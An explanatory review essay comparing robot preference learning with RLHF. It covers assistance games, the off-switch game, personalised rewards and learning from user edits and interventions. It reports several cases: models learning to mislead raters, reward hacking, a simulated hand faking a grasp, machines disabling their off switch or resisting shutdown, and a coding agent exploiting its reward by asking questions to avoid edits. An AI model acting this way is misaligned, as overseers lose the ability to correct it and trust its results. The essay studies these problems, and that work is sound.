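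However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code behind these numbers had major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments are therefore in doubt but not refuted, and none of the figures in the table is a safe estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, which they consider clear in theory and already seen in production systems. But their review removes the best controlled measurement of that incentive.

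Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with them even when they have all the relevant facts, and more time to check would not necessarily change that. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. They also report that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. But in the part of the Sharma study that used human judges, the prompt told the model to deceive them. That part shows that people can be misled this way, but it is weaker evidence that normal training teaches a model to mislead them.

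### What became of the robot researchers' remedies?

Roboticists knew early on that teachers are unreliable. Bobu and colleagues had their robot infer how reliable a person was, Lee and colleagues built simulated teachers with various weaknesses, and Chan and colleagues modelled particular biases. Whether these methods also help with text is a separate question.

A robot can infer that a person is unreliable when their choices look random to it. But a neural reward model can represent flattery, so if a rater consistently prefers flattery, the model fits their choices well and their estimated reliability stays high.

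Modelling a bias requires knowing its form. Short-sightedness and a poor sense of gravity can each be written as a change to one part of a planning problem. There is no such simple formula for being impressed by a confident tone, and learning the bias from data is difficult. Hong and colleagues cite researchers who tried to learn biases across similar tasks and concluded that it was hard without prior knowledge. Lang and colleagues cite a result that a person's way of choosing cannot be learned alongside her values without further assumptions about her.

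Language-model researchers have mostly kept the standard choice model, as Asghari and colleagues did in 2026. Distributional preference learning comes closest to being an adopted remedy, but it too is a research experiment on reward models. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the originators of the assistance game, co-authored that work.

Another option is to influence people to answer as the model assumes. Knox proposed this in his talk, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues it. Robot researchers had already done something similar when they asked participants to rank the features before answering questions, and developers' written guidelines may have a comparable effect on raters. Such steps can make people's answers more consistent with one another and with the formula. They would not help the rater with the silent log, because she already answers exactly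 as the noisy-choice model predicts, given what she believes.

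## Have assistants that treat the goal as unknown been scaled up?

The methods covered so far use the person mainly as a source of data. In an assistance game, the person is a second player who acts alongside the machine and can adapt to it.

In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define, the two players see each other's actions and receive the same reward at every step:

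R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies that earns the most total reward. The reward is the person's, so a robot that sees her reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to get coffee for itself.

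Their example shows why it matters that the person can adapt. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But from two paperclips the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it began by treating all values of θ as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes but gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

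Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach. A robot that ignores this learns less than it could. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is best under both of two goals, a robot that assumes the person is acting alone can't become certain of the right goal from seeing her take that action, however reliable she is. If the two goals start out equally likely, and the first has only that best action while the second has one other, seeing the shared action raises the probability of the first goal only to two-thirds.

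RLHF has no equivalent of this exchange. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF discourages models from asking questions or hedging because it trains them to produce highly rated single replies. In an assistance game, a question that brings no immediate reward can increase later reward by leading to a better action. Stuart Russell built a general proposal for AI on this idea. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states its principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

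### The off switch

The best-known result about assistance games concerns a robot that can disable its own off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide whether to let it go ahead. Acting is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose U is either +1 or −1, and the robot assigns probability p to +1. If the robot acts at once, it earns 2p − 1 on average. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person decides wrongly with probability e, it earns p − e on average.

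| Robot's probability that the action is good | Best result without waiting | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 10% of the time | Waiting, person errs 27% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

With even odds and a person who never errs, waiting gains half a unit. When p is at least 0.5, the gain is 1 − p − e, which shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The robot should wait only if the person errs less often than the robot would acting alone. The last column is the error rate of a noisy-choice person facing a reward gap of 1. The robot should consult such a person at even odds, but not when it is 90 per cent sure.

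This is sometimes the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because a robot that knows too little about what a person wants can't choose a sensible plan to propose. In their simulations, the loss grew with the number of plans available.

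Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person with limited rationality who sends the machine messages about her preferences. They again find that the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

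### What happens when the machine stops being unsure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this kind of deference does not last. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a machine that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone tries to switch it off. The machine rules out the first theory and considers the other two equally likely. Guessing between them would achieve, on average, half of what is possible, so switching off looks better than guessing if people would achieve more than half without the machine. But the machine can do better still by staying on, finding out which of the two theories is right, and acting on it. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, they have lost control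 of a machine that will soon be certain of a wrong theory.

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges part of this problem. Its robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. In the table's first row, waiting for a person who errs 10 per cent of the time yields 0.40. Disabling the switch and learning the truth elsewhere yields 0.50 minus the utility lost in learning it, which is better whenever that loss is below 0.10.

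In the same article, Russell replies by comparing a method for learning human values to an algorithm for square roots. He says that nobody can guess the root of a trillion-digit number, but that writing down a correct procedure is real progress. He also maintains that the machine would let itself be switched off in the end, for the reasons in the original analysis. Yudkowsky grants that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argues that a machine with a faulty rule will learn the wrong goal and then have no reason to accept correction.

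The disagreement depends largely on whether the true goal is among the machine's candidates. If it is, the machine stops deferring as it learns what people want, and people mainly lose protection against its other mistakes. If the true goal is missing, more evidence can make the machine confident in a wrong one, as happened with the cup-carrying robot, but with higher stakes. Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to treat a person as unreliable when her behaviour fits none of the hypotheses. That could backfire here, because a robot in the off-switch game has less reason to wait for a person's decision if it thinks she is unreliable.

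Deference can also fail before the machine has learned anything. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1, take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, or shut down, which is worth 0. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it expects at least 2 from the risky action either way, so it takes that action even if the person advises against it or orders a shutdown. If θ is 1, the person then loses 50. This happens in only 5 per cent of cases, but it brings the average result down to about −1 even if everything else goes as well as possible.

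Carey's partial remedy is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the state in which the button works. Carey also considers an earlier proposal, in which the robot follows orders for a while and checks whether its model predicts them, but points out that the robot remains vulnerable to errors this test doesn't cover. He argues that because a shutdown button exists for cases where other safeguards have failed, it should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on a correct prior over everything people value, though he does not claim that uncertainty is useless.

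### Building houses with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

A more practical objection is that nobody could solve assistance games of a useful size. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating a team with private information. But the POMDP still has a state for every combination of world state and possible goal, and even fairly small POMDPs are hard to solve. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

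Laidlaw and colleagues ran their own test in Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1. The plans come from houses that people had designed, and Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at about 10⁴⁰⁰.

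They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained this way could build a house when given the plan, but was almost no help without it. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to do very little. Even with adjustments to the reward and training, the best version built only 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose the assistant's next action. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's block changes from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw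 and colleagues turned off the search after training.

The task is easier than the number of possible goals, about 10⁴⁰⁰, suggests. Singling one out would take about 1,300 bits if all were equally likely, but it takes fewer because houses have walls, floors and roofs in predictable places. The assistant also stores ten probabilities for each position, about 11,000 numbers in all, rather than a list of whole houses. That is enough to score a move because the reward adds up block by block. The quality of an essay or a legal argument doesn't add up part by part like this, so a language-model version would need another way to represent its belief about the goal.

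Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the person being assisted. Two assumed that people act almost optimally for their reward, and one of these approximates the noisy-choice model. Both predicted real players' actions badly and built much faster than real players, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. This is direct evidence, from a task far larger than the robot studies, that the usual assumption of near-optimal behavior can make an assistant less useful.

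The main comparison used stand-ins for two stages of language-model training. A "pretrained" assistant learned to predict people's actions from 10,000 simulated building sessions, and a fine-tuned version then learned to imitate an expert human helper. The table gives the results with the best simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Block changes by the person | Share built by the assistant |
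|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house several times, alone and with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than on their own. AssistanceZero showed several behaviors known from robotics research that no one had programmed into it. For example, when a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them, treating the correction as evidence about the plan.

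The study did not compare assistance games with RLHF, although the paper presents them as an alternative to it. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually compares single responses, and that a rater could hardly tell whether stepping left or stepping up was more helpful. The baselines were also at a disadvantage. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero practised with a simulated person and a reward computed from the true plan. The experiment shows that large assistance games are solvable when the developer has a supply of known goals and an accurate simulator, but not that they produce better assistants than RLHF.

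### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how the method might work for language models. The players' actions would be messages, and the hidden goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description at the end and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that convinced the simulated user it had succeeded without completing the task would still get a low score. In a programming version, the goal would be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user.

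Instead of relying on the rater's judgement, the plan assumes that the written description captures what the user wants and that a language model behaves like a real user. The Minecraft results suggest that the second assumption matters a lot.

Later papers have taken up parts of the idea. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) gives the problem of agreeing on a task the same mathematical form as the reduced assistance game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) generalises the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask for oversight. But this agent asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the person wants. Neither paper trains a language model at scale by solving an assistance game.

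### Models trained to ask

Asking a clarifying question is the part of the assistance game that language-model researchers have pursued most directly. A simple calculation shows when it is worthwhile. Suppose an assistant's best interpretation of a request is right with probability q, a correct result is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs c but settles the matter. The assistant should ask whenever

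q < 1 − c

With a cost of 0.1, it should ask if it is less than 90 per cent sure.

Untrained models do not follow this rule well. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests dialogues where it may be unclear what the user is referring to. By default, a model asked a question in 52 per cent of the cases that needed none and did not ask in 74 per cent of the cases that needed one. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so the problem may not be a failure to notice it. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) also describes clarifying questions as rare in practice, despite several training methods designed to encourage them.

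Supervised fine-tuning is the method closest to pure imitation, since the model copies examples of when to ask and when to answer. It can work well, as in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, where a fine-tuned model stopped after the right number of questions in 89 per cent of the dialogues that needed two and 67 per cent of those that needed three. But this training doesn't require the model to work out how useful a question would be.

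Other methods reward the consequences of asking. *Let Me Clarify* describes one that simulates the rest of the conversation after each possible question, scores the question by the accuracy of the final answer, and trains the model by DPO to prefer useful questions. This has most of the elements of an assistance game: a simulated user with a hidden intention, an assistant that can't see it, and a score that depends on it. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for both when it asks and what it asks. The model also writes out its reasoning about what it is unsure of, separately from the question it asks the user. The paper reports more successful tasks and shorter dialogues.

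The rewards need careful design. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward based on information gain with a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous. The model asked useful questions but seldom when trained with only the information-gain reward, and asked more often but less productively with only the bonus. In one run in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a model trained with reinforcement learning stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training dialogues. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 per cent of the dialogues that needed two or three. An assistant that tracked its remaining uncertainty and weighed it correctly would have asked again.

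So this training can teach more than imitation, but the results don't establish that the models represent uncertainty about the goal. Rewarding good final answers encourages a model to estimate q internally, which it could do without outputting a probability. AssistanceZero's success without search shows that a trained network can act sensibly under uncertainty without calculating every possible outcome as it goes. But a model could instead learn to ask questions in response to certain kinds of wording. Both kinds of model would behave alike on familiar requests, but only one that weighs its uncertainty should adjust if questions became more burdensome, mistakes more serious, or the user less reliable.

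Existing training gives little indication of which has happened. The bonus in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* relies on human labels of which requests are ambiguous, so people have already made part of the judgement for the model. The simulated user always cooperates and answers accurately, and the paper leaves noisy or human answers to future work. It also tests only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

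The uncertainty in these studies is also narrower than in the original theory. When a model asks which of two files to delete, it is uncertain only about what the request means, and the user's reply resolves that. Its training still treats a correct answer as the goal. The off-switch result requires a machine that, even after understanding an instruction, assigns some probability that carrying it out would be bad for the person.

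## Does it matter that the robot tasks were physical?

When people call the robot tasks physical, they mean several properties that usually occur together when someone teaches a robot arm. The person can watch the whole motion, a planner can immediately turn the learned reward into a new motion, and the person can push the arm to indicate a slightly different motion that would be better. None of these properties requires a body, and some text tasks have them too.

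### Judging a behaviour by watching it

When a robot arm carries a cup across a table, the person teaching it can judge the motion easily because it takes only a few seconds and happens in full view. A physical task can still be hard to judge, as with the simulated hand that fooled its raters by only appearing to grasp an object. Conversely, most people can read two one-line replies faster than they can watch two robot motions. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık lists having to watch several motions as a drawback of comparisons. When his group let people watch one motion and say in words what to change, learning took almost half as long as it did from comparisons.

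Text tasks vary far more in length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, typically works for about 45 seconds before stopping, but that the longest one in a thousand runs lasted over 45 minutes. Few people would sit through runs that long, though a typical one is easy to watch.

### Planning a motion or training a model

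In Bajcsy and colleagues' study, the robot replanned after every push. The engineers knew how the arm would respond to commands, so a planner could search for the path that scored best under the new reward weights. If the result was still wrong, the person pushed again. In standard RLHF, the model goes through a long round of training, usually against a fixed reward, before people judge the results.

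Planning with a wrong reward is no safer than training on one, because a planner also looks for the highest score. Alice's robot ended up in the lava this way. The arm was safer because it had a limited range of smooth paths and a person beside it who could object immediately. Tien and colleagues' robots had neither protection, and they failed on physical tasks in much the same way language models do.

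A language model's environment can also be more predictable than a robot's. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding agent. They argue that coding suits reinforcement learning partly because a coding environment is easier to simulate accurately than a robot's. They say the user is the hard part to simulate.

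### What counts as a small change

A robot can bend its path in the direction of a push because there is a sensible way to measure the distance between two paths. Averaging the old path and the new one gives another path, probably of intermediate quality.

The usual measure of distance between texts is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It is a poor guide to meaning. Inserting the word "not" counts as one change but can reverse what a sentence means, and a paraphrase that requires dozens of changes may keep the meaning the same.

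Suppose a person pushes a robot arm so that the cup it carries travels two units lower. Because the joints move together, the cup also comes half a unit closer to her. Before the push, the robot thought it equally likely that she wanted the cup low or wanted it near. The noisy-choice model gives the new path a probability of 0.88 if she wants the cup low and 0.62 if she wants it near, so the robot's belief that she wants it low rises only from 0.5 to 0.59. The robot also can't tell from the push whether she stopped because the cup was low enough or because pushing was tiring. But it can carry the next cup slightly lower still and see whether she pushes it back up.

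Suppose an assistant drafts a 120-word email for her, and she deletes a 50-word paragraph that apologises for a delay and explains its cause. She may like short emails, dislike apologising, or want to keep the cause private. If the deletion is worth one unit under each explanation, its probability is 0.73 under all three, and the assistant learns nothing about which is right. The edit distance is also 50 words in every case. The assistant can't go a little further in the same direction, because each explanation implies a different next email.

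The push looks clearer partly because an engineer gave the robot only two explanations to consider. The person pushing might also have lowered the cup because it blocked her view or was too full. If the robot had to consider any possible reason, the push would be nearly as ambiguous as the edit. The arm's real advantage is that "a bit more of the same" has a definite meaning for a movement. But text has content that a force on an arm lacks, so a language model can read the deleted paragraph and recognise it as an apology.

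### Learning from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses that advantage. Its method, CIPHER, assumes that each edit reflects a preference that can be stated in a few words, such as "bullet points, brief". After a substantial edit, a language model writes a description of the preference that would explain it. For a new document, CIPHER finds the descriptions stored for the most similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. The model's weights never change, so a correction can affect the next draft, much as a push affects the arm's next plan.

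GPT-4 simulated a user for 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 rounds of writing emails from notes. The simulated user's hidden preferences depended on the type of document, for example bullet points for encyclopaedia pages and tweets with emojis for scientific abstracts. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. An assistant given the true preferences reduced it by 86 and 94 per cent.

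Two simpler methods inferred one description for the user and applied it to every document. On summaries, they increased the edits by 20 and 35 per cent compared with learning nothing. Participants in the robot studies taught one task at a time, so a single set of weights was enough.

This study also used edit distance to measure success. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that measure works. A writing model was given different subsets of the user's true preferences, and the completeness of each subset was compared with how much the user changed the text. A perfect measure would give a correlation of −1. On Gao, Taymanov and colleagues' tasks, the correlation was about −0.4. On a revised set of tasks, where the simulated user wrote her own version from scratch, it was 0.01 or −0.11, depending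 on how the preferences were scored. Edit distance can be high even when the model has the right preferences, because two texts written to the same preferences can differ in most of their words.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also show that the assistant's draft influences the user's final text. Someone who would have written three lines may accept ten after trimming two. The robot researchers' effort penalty allows for this in principle, since it assumes that people stop short of their ideal when going further is hard work. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoid the problem by learning only from what the user writes without a draft. Their method revises its description of the user's preferences until the model's text resembles hers, then removes any part of the description that her other writing doesn't support. It improved on CIPHER by 33 per cent, again with a language model simulating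 the user.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, connect edits to the noisy-choice model. An edit provides a comparison, because the new version presumably beats the draft. It also provides an example to imitate, and a cost in the form of the amount changed. To justify the comparison, they assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

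where q(y′ | x, y) is the chance that the user turns draft y into y′, and π\* is the ideal model for that user. Under this assumption the pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can use them for DPO.

The assumption doesn't account for cutting a paragraph being easier than writing one. Take two versions of an email, one with an extra paragraph, that are equally good and equally likely as drafts. If a person would cut the paragraph twice as often as she would add it, the fitted reward is higher for the short version by log 2, or about 0.69. Collecting more edits would not remove this bias. The robot formula does include a penalty for effort, but the penalty is the same for a change in either direction.

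Misra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 to 20,000 simulated edits per task. One simulated user applied all her preferences in every edit, and the other applied only some each time. The table shows how much the thorough user later had to change, as a multiple of the response's length.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
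|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on drafts and edits | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked best when the edits already achieved what the user wanted. Learning from comparisons requires only that the edit be an improvement, which is closer to how Bajcsy and colleagues treated a push. But DPO, which learns from comparisons, made summaries worse than no training in one case, so the choice of method matters. Misra and colleagues add that, in theory, learning the cost itself can need the least data when the cost is a simple function, such as a weighted sum of a few features. They did not test that method because it was hard to implement.

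Real users have had only a small part in this research. Three people edited some of CIPHER's summaries, but they followed preferences that the researchers assigned. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) did use logs of real conversations, training models on what users said when a reply disappointed them. Including the content of the complaints helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex questions.

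### Agents that people can interrupt

A language-model agent that writes code or uses websites is more like the robot arm than a chatbot is, because it acts in steps and a person can stop it partway. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let it act without asking permission in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with 20 per cent for new users. They seem to check fewer individual steps and intervene when something looks wrong.

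Most corrections to a coding agent come after it has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and objected in another 45.7 per cent, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. About 59 per cent of the code that agents produced survived into the users' saved versions. Feedback is clearly plentiful, although a language model classified the objections and developers who publish their logs may not be typical.

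The feedback is harder to interpret. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 14 per cent, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A method that treated every interruption as evidence of a bad action would often learn the wrong thing.

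Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, found a similar mixture when 20 people each did 20 tasks with an agent that used websites. People stepped in to fix mistakes, to get past obstacles such as captchas, and to express preferences they had not mentioned. Some had not thought to specify a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. This supports the robot researchers' case for corrections, because these people could not have stated that preference in advance. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would intervene, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8 per cent more useful. The models do not infer a reward from the interventions, however.

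Bıyık's group tries to infer more, including from the times when nobody intervenes. Their method, MILE, assumes that a person compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(her action) − Q(robot's expected action) − c)

Here Q is the long-term value of an action, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. With c = 1, she intervenes 16 per cent of the time if the two actions are equally good and 84 per cent of the time if hers is better by 2. So if she leaves the robot alone, its action was probably acceptable, provided she was paying attention.

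Users of coding agents often aren't paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command. In a study by the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6 per cent rejected it. If people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 1.12, while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by about 4.5.

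The two rates come from different groups of people, and Anthropic published them to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check. But even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 1.6. Users were much more critical of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting, rejecting 39 per cent. A plan, like the arm's path, lets the person judge the whole course of action at once.

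### Training on what users do

Some developers already train on these reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is p, its average reward is p − 0.25, so the model should show it only when p is above 25 per cent. After training with a more elaborate version of this reward, the model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

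RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Doing nothing counts as rejection here but as approval in MILE. Both readings make sense, because an ignored suggestion disappears while an ignored robot keeps acting. As Jeon and colleagues argued for robots, what a signal means depends on what the person could have done instead.

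Cursor's coding agent, Composer, also learns from users' reactions, and the company can release an updated version every five hours. Cursor reports that, in a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

Training also exposed faults in the reward. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have made fewer and fewer edits. This loophole produced behavior that, from outside, would have looked like the deference that assistance games are meant to produce. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and revised the reward.

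These systems treat the user's reaction as the reward, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues treated a push on the robot as evidence about an underlying reward. Neither account from Cursor describes using an individual user's reactions to infer what that user wants.

### Robots that no longer use a short list of features

Many roboticists have abandoned low-dimensional rewards, which they would have little reason to do if physical tasks were naturally suited to them. Bıyık describes generalist robot policies, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. One of them, Octo, learned from hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. Adapting such a policy to a new task usually takes hundreds more demonstrations from people skilled at operating the robot remotely.

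The rewards have changed too. ReWiND, a method from Bıyık's group, trains a network to estimate from video how far a robot has progressed with a written instruction. Pretrained networks process the images and words, and a smaller trained network combines them, which is similar to how a language model's reward model is arranged. ReWiND creates examples of failure by playing part of a successful demonstration backwards, so that a robot approaching a cup seems to drop it. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of further training with this reward improved pretrained policies by a factor of five.

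There is less evidence on corrections. Bıyık calls his group's work on interventions preliminary, and the gains he reports for pretrained policies come from written instructions and demonstrations. Those gains show that a physical task can use a learned, high-dimensional reward, but not that a large robot policy can learn efficiently from interventions.

MILE has a close parallel in language-model training. Its first version used action values, Q. Bıyık's group then assumed that people choose Boltzmann-rationally, which let them rewrite the formula in terms of the robot's policy. This removed the separate step of optimising a policy against those values. DPO removes the same step from RLHF by a similar substitution.

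## Where do small feature spaces return in language models?

As roboticists moved towards large learned rewards, some language-model researchers began using small feature spaces to adapt chatbots to individual users. They describe a user's reward as a few weights on a fixed set of functions, as the robot studies did. Personalisation is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of the older robotics algorithms on text. The main difference is that the functions are learned from other people's comparisons instead of chosen by an engineer.

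### Shared functions and personal weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward of user i as

rᵢ(x,y) = wᵢ · φ(x,y)

where φ(x,y) is a short list of scores that a neural network gives to answer y, and wᵢ holds that user's weights. All users share the same scores, which the researchers call base reward functions. Splitting the reward in this way is called reward factorisation.

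To find the base functions, Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs comparisons that record who made them, with several people judging the same pairs. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge three pairs of answers, and their reward gaps between the first and second answer are as follows:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cleo's row is half of Ana's plus half of Ben's, so two base functions are enough to describe all three people. For a table with many people and pairs, a standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few rows needed to approximately rebuild the others. Real data consists of choices instead of reward gaps, so the technique gives only a rough first answer. Shenfeld and colleagues then adjust the base functions and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

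The solution isn't unique. Ana's and Cleo's rows could equally well be the base functions, since Ben's row is twice Cleo's minus Ana's. So, unlike clearance or speed in the robot studies, a base function need not match anything people have a name for. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main directions afterwards, with descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal".

For a new user, the program keeps the base functions fixed and fits only her weights, as the robot did. This takes far fewer comparisons than training a reward model on one user's answers alone, which needed over 500 to reach full performance in the same study.

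*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward model that other developers trained and keeps its last internal layer, which has 4,096 outputs, fixed. The method learns a matrix that reduces those outputs to between 2 and 50 base rewards, with the number chosen by testing on held-out data. With five base rewards, for example, the matrix has 20,480 entries, but each user has only five weights. By the earlier count of 3.3 bits per weight, a new user would have to supply about 17 bits, instead of the 13,600 needed to weight all 4,096 outputs separately. The remaining information comes from pretraining and from earlier users' answers.

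### Fifteen questions for a new user

Shenfeld and colleagues also choose which comparisons to show. For a pair with feature difference ψ, they measure how uncertain the reward gap is by

√(ψᵀ H⁻¹ ψ), with H = κI + sum over past answers of p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

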